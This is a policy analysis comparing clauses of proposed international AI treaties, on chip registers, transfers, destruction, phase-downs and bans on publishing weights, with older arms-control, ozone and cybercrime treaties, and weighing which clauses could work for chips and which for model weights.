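Wassenaar's lists include software and technical knowledge as well as equipment. In 2013 its members added software for breaking into computers. Security researchers protested that the wording would also cover the tools and reports they exchange to fix security flaws, and in 2017 the members added exemptions for disclosing flaws and responding to attacks. A list of dangerous model abilities would face the same problem, because a model that finds security flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders.

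The lists also exempt most software in the public domain, which they define as software available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". An ordinary open-weight release would probably qualify. Lawyers could dispute whether a release under a licence like Kimi K3's does, because that licence requires big sellers of access to make a separate agreement.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 took a similar approach to model weights. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to most countries. The rule exempted published weights, and it also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since controlling those models would have achieved nothing. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the government announced that it would not enforce the rule.

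The rule's computing threshold was 25 times the amount used to train DeepSeek-R1, so a closed model trained with that amount would have fallen well below it. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban that training run. The rule's exemption for published models matters more. A company needed permission to send its best model to a customer in India, yet it could have put the same file on a public website without permission. Officials had reason to think companies would not give away their most valuable product, but a treaty meant to keep dangerous models from spreading could not rely on commercial self-interest.

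### Whether publishing weights is speech

A ban on publishing weights might also violate the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech. A treaty would not avoid this problem, because the Supreme Court's leading opinion in a 1957 case held that no international agreement can override the Constitution. In 2024 a group of civil-society organisations and academics, led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, warned the government that courts might strike down export controls on published weights, citing rulings in the encryption cases that source code can be protected speech.

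Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks model weights should not get the protection that judges gave source code. Judges protected source code because programmers read it and use it to explain ideas to each other. Nobody reads billions of weights for their meaning, and their main use is to make a computer do something. He accepts that weights resemble scientific data in some ways, but argues that people seldom use them to describe anything.

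The history of encryption export controls supports his argument. In 1997, PGP's supporters got around the export rules by printing its source code in books, posting them to Europe and scanning the pages. Printing a trillion one-byte weights, at two characters a weight and 5,000 characters a page, would take 400 million pages, and no reader would learn anything from them. His argument is weaker for small research models, whose weights scientists do study and compare, but a rule on dangerous models would rarely affect those.

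Even if courts decided that weights are speech, a restriction on publishing them might survive. In a 2001 case about a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, a federal appeal court held that the First Amendment covered the code but still upheld an order against distributing it. Rozenshtein says that when someone publishes weights to make a political point, the government would have to show an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and a restriction no greater than necessary. A limit based on training FLOP could fail the second condition because it deliberately covers many harmless models.

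He also distinguishes weights from the research papers and readable code behind them, which he thinks deserve protection. If he is right, the draft's ban on publishing certain AI research is more vulnerable to legal challenge than a ban on publishing the models.

### Images that are illegal to hold

Criminal law in many countries already forbids some files. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, requires its parties, of which there are about 80, to make it a crime to produce, offer or distribute sexual images of children through a computer system. They must also outlaw possession unless they opt out of that provision. The Convention has no inventories or inspectors. Instead, police in one country can ask another to preserve data before it is lost, and every party keeps a contact point open around the clock.

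Companies do most of the detection. Their software turns each uploaded image into a short code that stays nearly the same after cropping or resizing, then compares it with the codes of known child sexual abuse images. The American clearing house for reports of this material received 36 million in 2023. Police also work together across borders, and they arrested 337 users in 38 countries when they took down a South Korean site called Welcome to Video.

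The law has not eliminated images of child sexual abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that gets them removed, confirmed more than 290,000 web pages containing or linking to them in 2024. The law is still worth having because convictions may protect children and removing the images spares victims further exposure.

Weights would be harder to police in this way. These images have no lawful use for ordinary people, nearly every government condemns them, and a police officer can recognise one by looking at it. Copies of a listed model might be recognisable too, since light fine-tuning leaves most weights almost unchanged. But an owner can reorder the units inside each layer of a network, along with their connections, so that it gives the same answers while almost every weight is in a different place. Software that searches for copies would have to undo the reordering, and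 it would still miss a distilled model.

### A rule about release

Software export controls exempt publication. American encryption rules began exempting publicly posted source code in 2000, Wassenaar exempts software in the public domain, and the 2025 rule exempted published model weights. These exemptions make sense because export controls are meant to keep a technology from particular countries, which is pointless once everybody has it. A rule against the spread of dangerous models would have to prohibit publishing them, and it would have to apply before they are released.

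Such a rule would be easier to verify than a test ban, since nobody can publish a model in secret and governments would know which few companies to watch. Governments could write the duty into ordinary criminal law, as parties to the Budapest Convention do, and require hosting sites to remove listed files. An anonymous leak would be harder to punish, but investigators could at least look for its source inside one company.

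A secret transfer between two governments would leave no public trace, and the Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk of trusting a state's promise when violations are hidden. Prosecution also comes too late to retrieve the file. Making a model illegal and inconvenient to get would still help against fraud or ordinary hacking, where harm grows with the number of users, but it would do very little to prevent harm that needs only one copy and a determined owner.

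## Which treaty provisions work for chips, which for models, and which fail

A rule against publishing a dangerous model doesn't require an inventory, but many of the clauses that drafters copy from older treaties do. The table checks eleven common clauses against four properties of uranium, nerve agents and CFCs: each unit is in one place at a time and can be permanently destroyed, the material can be detected, its definition is fixed, and the harm per unit stays steady. The last column assumes that the drafter only replaced the substance named in the older treaty with "weights".

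| Clause | Older treaty | What it relies on | AI chips | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration and inventory | Chemical Weapons Convention, Article III | One place at a time, fixed definition | Works, though small clusters are hard to find | Fails, because a list of copies can't rule out others |
| Material balance | IAEA safeguards | One place at a time | Works, with an exact count | Fails |
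| Transfer licensing | Chemical Weapons Convention, Verification Annex | One place at a time, detection | Works, except for rented chips | Binds only honest companies |
| Supply under safeguards | NPT, Article III | One place at a time | Works while inspectors have access | Fails for the file, works for a model run as a service |
| Trade ban with non-parties | Montreal Protocol, Article 4 | One place at a time, detection | Works while few companies make chips | Works only until publication |
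| Baseline freeze and phase-down | Montreal Protocol, Article 2A | Steady harm per unit, known total | Weak, because better algorithms offset the cuts | Fails, because nobody knows the total |
| Certified destruction | Chemical Weapons Convention, Article IV | Permanent destruction | Works | Fails |
| Routine and challenge inspection | IAEA safeguards, Chemical Weapons Convention | Detection | Works for finding chips, partly for their use | Works only with the owner's help |
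| Non-assistance | NPT, Article I | None of the four | Works | Works as a promise, without a physical check |
| Permitted purposes | Chemical Weapons Convention, Article II | None, though quantities are evidence | As good as chip-use verification | Weak, because one copy serves any purpose |
| Fast amendment of technical lists | Montreal Protocol, Chemical Weapons Convention | Fixed definition | Works, if much faster | Works for training limits, not for lists of models |

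### Registering and inspecting chips

The Chemical Weapons Convention's 30-day deadline for declarations is realistic because a government normally knows where its own army keeps nerve gas. AI chips mostly belong to companies, so Scher and colleagues allow 120 days. In that time each government must find every covered chip cluster, move it into a declared building and send the technical body a register. The register lists the chips' location, type and number, how they are connected, and any serial numbers. Governments must update it at least every 90 days.

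The drafters' plan for finding the chips doesn't fit Article V's 120-day deadline. It puts clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but allows two years for the smallest. A government that followed the plan exactly would be in breach from day 121. Scher and colleagues mention staged deadlines in their commentary, but the article itself should include them, because it is harder to accuse a dishonest government of breaking a rule that honest ones break by default. The website of If Anyone Builds It describes the text as a starting point that may contain foolish mistakes.

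Challenge inspections are for sites that a government has not declared. The draft permits at most 20 a year in any one country. The lower estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite is 10,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts worldwide. If one country had a tenth of these, inspectors would need 50 years to visit each of its sites once. The clause therefore works only when an informant or an intelligence agency has already identified a suspect building.

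Inspectors can confirm that chips are present more easily than they can determine what the chips are doing. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles posed a similar problem because it banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), looked identical from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons that came through the casing, because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. The paper argues that arms control has relied on measurements like this, which trained experts can check against an objective standard, and that nobody has an equivalent for detecting harmful AI behaviour in advance.

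That is right about models, but governments can change how a data centre is built. Hatz reports that Hickey, drawing on the same missile treaty in 2024, argued that states should make permitted and restricted AI systems technically easier to distinguish. Slow cables between groups of chips would do this by making a site that can only run models visibly different from one that can train them. Article VII of the draft lets the technical body limit cable speed, memory speed and number formats.

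### Moving chips

The draft's rule on moving chips closely resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous group. The left-hand column follows the Convention's text as FAS publishes it.

| | Schedule 1 chemicals | AI chips in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | "Not less than 30 days before any transfer", from both states | "no less than 14 days before the planned transfer", even within one country |
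| Approval | Not required | The technical body "must approve any transfer before it proceeds" |
| Who may receive | Other parties only | Parties, with a presumption of approval, while outsiders face a presumption of denial |
| Purpose | Research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection | Any use that inspectors can verify as permitted |
| Passing on | Chemicals "shall not be retransferred to a third State" | Each new move needs new notice and approval |
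| Exception | Up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic use | Emergency moves for safety or security, with no limit on number |

The permitted purposes for Schedule 1 chemicals are narrow because, according to the WTO, these chemicals pose a high risk and have little or no peaceful use. AI chips have many peaceful uses, so the drafters presume approval between parties.

Suppose a company wants to move 512 H100s from Ireland to Japan. The technical body gets two weeks' notice and checks the serial numbers against the Irish register. Inspectors may watch the loading, and both governments agree the route and the handover with the technical body. When the chips arrive, Ireland's total falls by 512 and Japan's should rise by 512. If Japan's rises by only 504, an eight-chip server is missing. Inspectors can identify it from the serial numbers, which is a clearer result than they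 ever get at a reprocessing plant.

If the same clause covered weights, sending a copy to Japan could take only minutes and would not change Ireland's total. The two-week wait would apply only to companies that chose to give notice, and a company that meant to cheat would not. The clause would still be of some use for a guarded model, since a company opening a second site would have to show inspectors that the new building was secure before sending the weights there.

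The AI draft will need exceptions like those in the last row of the table. Parties to the Convention added the one for saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that laboratories need for tests, and it took effect in 1999, according to OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. For tiny amounts of the poison, notice can now come as late as the transfer itself. On a plain reading, the AI draft's notice rule covers any AI chip, so a university would have to wait two weeks for an international body's permission to post one faulty H100 for repair. That can't be the intent, because the draft's commentary rejects registering every sale of loose chips.

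If an AI treaty exempted all small shipments, a smuggler could send 15 chips at a time. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits a state to acquiring one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals a year in total, whatever the size of each delivery. An AI treaty could similarly exempt small shipments up to a yearly total for each recipient.

The draft's emergency exception is too loose. A government could cite a fire risk, move 10,000 chips overnight and inform the technical body "as soon as practicable". That many chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a day or so without monitoring, so the exception needs to cap the number of chips or require an inspector to travel with them.

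### Broken chips

According to NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, the Convention's special category for old chemical weapons covers those made before 1925, and those made between 1925 and 1946 that "have deteriorated to such extent that they can no longer be used". Somebody therefore has to judge the condition of a shell from 1940 to decide whether it belongs in the category.

The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids that judgement by requiring that broken, defective and surplus chips "continue to be treated as functional chips" until the technical body has arranged for someone to certify their destruction. Nobody may destroy a chip without oversight, or salvage or sell its parts without permission.

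The stricter rule makes sense because a technician can often repair a board with one failed component, whereas a decayed nerve agent doesn't recover. Suppose a data centre with 10,000 H100s reports 300 failures in a year. If the operator could strike them off the register itself, it might then have 200 of them repaired. Those 200 untracked chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 58 days. Under the draft, the register stays at 10,000 until inspectors certify that all 300 have been destroyed, then falls to 9,700. In the meantime, inspectors can count the working chips in the racks and the dead ones in storage.

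The rule costs owners the resale value of old chips, and Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy broken ones at a reduced price. Governments could also tie new production to destruction. The draft allows production to replace ageing chips, and a destruction certificate would clearly prove that a chip needed replacing. Similarly, the Montreal Protocol allows a party to subtract the CFCs it destroys from its production.

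Neither AI draft includes a procedure for certifying that a model has been deleted, which is sensible because nobody could prove the deletion. But the draft by Scher and colleagues might still require such proof. Under Article XII, military action against a state can end once inspectors have verified the surrender or destruction of its chip clusters or "ASI-enabling assets" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). The draft gives chipmaking equipment as an example of these assets but doesn't define the term. If the term included model weights, the state could never show that it had met this condition. The draft should limit the term to physical equipment.

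### A yearly cut

Article 2A of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* required each industrialised country to keep its CFC consumption at or below its 1986 level, and then reduce it on a timetable. The closest clause in the AI draft lets the Executive Council "impose limits on total annual production of AI chips", but sets no baseline year or timetable.

Suppose the drafters added both, and the limit on the computing a country could use for training fell by a fifth of the baseline each year. The table compares this with the same cut in CFCs. The last two columns show how much training the remaining computing could do, relative to what the baseline could do in the first year. They use the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume and the 2.1-fold gain of Gundlach and colleagues.

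| Year | Limit | Ozone damage from CFCs | Training, threefold gain | Training, 2.1-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 240 | 168 |
| 2 | 60 | 60 | 540 | 265 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 1,080 | 370 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 1,620 | 389 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every cut in CFCs reduces the damage, but the capacity to train capable models keeps rising through four years of cuts to computing and falls only when the limit reaches zero. If training efficiency triples each year, governments would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year to keep that capacity level. Industrialised countries went from a freeze on CFCs to a limit of zero in about seven years. Over the same period, the world's stock of 20.2 million leading AI chips would have to shrink to about 9,200, or to about 112,000 at the slower rate of gain.

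The Protocol's national totals also suit CFCs better than AI training. Its 1987 text (EUR-Lex) lets one party transfer part of its production allowance to another for "industrial rationalization". This does not harm the ozone layer, because ten factories that each emit 10 tonnes do the same damage as one that emits 100. But a country could use an allowance of 10²⁵ FLOP for a thousand runs of 10²² or a single run of 10²⁵, and Scher and colleagues worry about the single run. They were right to cap each run instead of the national total. The limit on chip production then has the narrower purpose of stopping a country from building up enough chips for a quick breakout.

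A phase-down would also be much more expensive for AI than it was for CFCs. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), a talk the lead drafter gave before the draft came out, compares a CFC market of around $10 billion with Nvidia's stock-market value of $4 trillion. The ratio means little because it sets yearly sales against the value of a whole company, but an AI phase-down would clearly face far more opposition.

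### Changing the numbers quickly

An AI treaty depends on quick amendment much more than the older treaties did, because a fixed computing limit loses its force as the computing needed for a given ability falls. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can adjust the weights for ozone depletion without renegotiating the treaty, and parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can change its schedules by a simplified procedure. Even that procedure is slow, and the addition of Novichok agents to Schedule 1 took effect only in June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack. If the computing needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, it would fall about twelvefold in that time.

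Miotti proposes that governments review the limit at a conference in Geneva at least once a year, so it could be three times too high just before each meeting. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows immediate emergency cuts. It also lets the Executive Council amend the treaty without the consent of the other parties, who may only make recommendations, so the United States and China could together rewrite everyone's obligations. This is fast, but other governments may not want to sign on those terms.

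Novichok showed that the Convention can miss a new agent because it lists what is dangerous. The draft handles this problem better by listing the training techniques allowed above 10²² FLOP, so a new technique is banned above that threshold until the technical body approves it. The list can't cover secret runs, but if inspectors find an unlisted technique in a declared run, they have evidence that somebody did banned research.

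### Promises that need no inventory

Drafters can apply the NPT's promise not to assist to models as easily as to chips. Scher and colleagues list what counts as helping with banned research, including supervising it and providing the chips, because a company in one country can hire an engineer in a second who runs chips in a third. Each of the three governments would then be responsible for its part.

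Governments cannot physically check such promises when they concern a model. They can still check training indirectly through chips, and they can see when a model is published, but only informants and spies could reveal a secret transfer of weights to an ally.

A clause on permitted purposes works better for chips than for models, mainly because the draft puts the burden of proof on the owner, who must switch off any chip that inspectors can't clear. Ansari reports the view that the OPCW's control of precursors, the ingredients of chemical weapons, is a strong analogy for controls on computing. The analogy is useful but slightly off, because making a weapon uses up the precursors, while chips can be reused after training.

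Chips are more like the factories that made the weapons. States declared 97 of these under the Convention, and most are now destroyed. A state could also convert a factory to peaceful work under inspection, provided it became no easier to turn to weapons production than any ordinary plant. A data centre that stops training and keeps running older models under monitoring is similar, but much easier to turn back. Rebuilding a nerve-agent plant takes months of conspicuous work, while resuming training may only require replacing the slow cables, so inspectors would have to stay on site.

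### Return, recall and embargo

Article III of the NPT allows parties to supply nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons only if the IAEA can inspect it there. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that applies the same idea to chips. A member country could buy and use chips as long as they remain under inspection. To leave, it would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and first hand over or disable its chip clusters.

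North Korea left the NPT, tested a bomb in 2006 and kept its programme despite sanctions, so the drafters don't assume that a departing government would cooperate. They mention stronger arrangements that they left out of the text. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, chips could need regular licences from several governments, or the most important data centres could be placed in third countries, which could seize them. Any of these could make the return of chips enforceable.

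No such arrangement would get weights back from a recipient. A supplier who wants to keep control must keep the file and let customers use the model on the supplier's own chips. Miotti's draft requires states to prepare and regularly test emergency plans to stop the spread of a dangerous model, for instance by withdrawing access to its application programming interface (API), the connection through which customers' software reaches it. Withdrawing access can recall a hosted model but not an open-weight one. A treaty could make hosted access the only legal way to supply a model above some limit, which would be the nearest equivalent to supply under safeguards.

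A trade ban cannot keep published models from countries outside the treaty, because anyone can download them. For chips, the ban drafted by Scher and colleagues covers AI chips and also ordinary "advanced" chips, which the draft defines as those made with 28-nanometre technology or better. That technology is more than a decade old and is common in phones and cars, so a country that stayed out of the treaty would need the technical body's permission to import many everyday electronics parts. The Montreal Protocol also put pressure on countries that stayed out, but losing CFC imports was a much smaller threat.

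### What the drafts offer in place of the failed clauses

The main alternative to limiting possession of models is banning training. Miotti's draft does both, although only the training ban can be checked. Scher and colleagues dropped the possession limit. Both drafts set the training limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, but Miotti counts 32-bit operations and Scher and colleagues count 16-bit ones. A run of 1.5 × 10²⁴ 16-bit operations would break the Scher limit, but it might count as only 0.75 × 10²⁴ under Miotti's definition and be legal. Miotti doesn't explain how to convert between the two formats.

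Miotti also proposes a threshold below his limit, at 10²¹ FLOP, above which developers and users must show that they follow safety rules. The rules could include information security, outside audits and predictions of what a model will be able to do. Sixteen H100s reach 10²¹ FLOP in about 17 hours, so the rules would cover many small projects.

A duty to guard weights is the natural replacement for a ban on transfer, but none of the fifteen treaty articles by Scher and colleagues requires a company to protect the weights it already has. The articles protect training data from inspectors, forbid inspectors to take storage devices away, and list better security among the things governments could do beforehand. But a company with an unpublished model stronger than anything the treaty would allow could still keep it on an ordinary server. Adding a security article would be easy, and for closely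 held models it would probably do more good than any inventory.

Scher and colleagues rely on evaluations instead of a fixed definition of danger. They want the technical body to use the tests under Article XIII to revise the limits, and to notice when someone finds a new way of prompting an old model that makes it much more capable. But the article covers only models from declared training or post-training, so on a plain reading it leaves out the published models that people could prompt in new ways. The technical body could still download and test those models.

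The treaty's articles also conflict over who may see the tested models. Under Article XIII, governments will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. But Article X requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China, and Article IV lets that body collect copies of weights during training. Unless Article XIII takes precedence, the treaty itself would spread weights, for example by giving a French company's model to Washington and Beijing.

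If other measures fail, the draft allows "protective actions". A government with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may impose sanctions, sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. Force is a last resort except in emergencies. The government must publish its reasons, name its targets and state when it will stop, and other parties agree not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents Stuxnet, a reportedly American and Israeli computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

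These precedents again concern equipment in a known place. Bombing a data centre can stop a training run, but it does not affect weights that have already been copied elsewhere. The largest clusters could also finish a banned run within hours, while the Iranian plants took years to build.

The voting rules create another problem. The United States and China can each veto a challenge inspection, but a protective action needs no advance approval. The Council reviews it afterwards and decides by consensus, so either country could block a ruling against itself. The treaty would therefore let a government attack a building that it had been refused permission to inspect. The Chemical Weapons Convention's voting rule would be safer because it makes an inspection much harder to block.

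Some controls might not need a treaty. Ansari points to the Financial Action Task Force, through which governments coordinate their rules against money laundering without a formal agreement. Under a similar arrangement, cloud companies could check who their customers are, as banks do. These checks would help with rented chips sooner than a treaty could, but they would miss a government running a secret project on its own chips.

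### Whether a chip regime only buys time

Even if governments adopted every clause that works for chips, a critic could object that they had only postponed the problem. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous model needs, more countries learn to make chips, and published models stay in circulation. Eventually, dangerous models would need so few chips, of such an ordinary kind, that inspectors could not count them. If so, a government would pay for an inspectorate, give up a profitable industry and accept foreign inspectors in its data centres only to delay the problem.

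The drafters largely accept this description and regard the delay as the purpose. MIRI's *Summary* concedes that software is "considerably harder to monitor and regulate than nukes", which is why the plan concentrates on hardware. It describes the result as "breathing room" for research on safe design, coordination between governments and better protection of essential services. The treaty would lapse once researchers had a record of solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Scher and colleagues think the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but warn that new methods could weaken it. They kept both statements in the version published in July 2026.

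The reply is partly fair, since uranium controls have also mostly gained time. But a delay helps only if it lasts long enough for the work it is meant to allow. The drafters estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months, and that a pause by the United States and China without enforcement elsewhere would gain perhaps a couple of years. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, and they want governments to be ready to wait for decades.

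How long the chip rules would last depends mostly on the ban on research. Sixteen H100s would need about eight years to match the computing that trained DeepSeek-R1. If training efficiency kept tripling every year, then in a little over three years the same chips could get the same result in three months, provided that the model fitted in their memory. If the research ban slowed the improvement to 1.3-fold a year, reaching that point would take about 13 years. The 1.3 figure is only an illustration, because nobody knows how much a ban would slow progress.

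The research ban would also be the hardest part for governments to check, and Scher called its verification one of the weak points of the plan. The clauses that work best, on registers, shipments and scrap, therefore can't provide decades of delay without the ban, which relies largely on interviews and informants. The drafters respond that governments should start early, while dangerous models still take many chips. That is a good reason to hurry, but it also means the case for this particular treaty gets weaker every year that governments wait.
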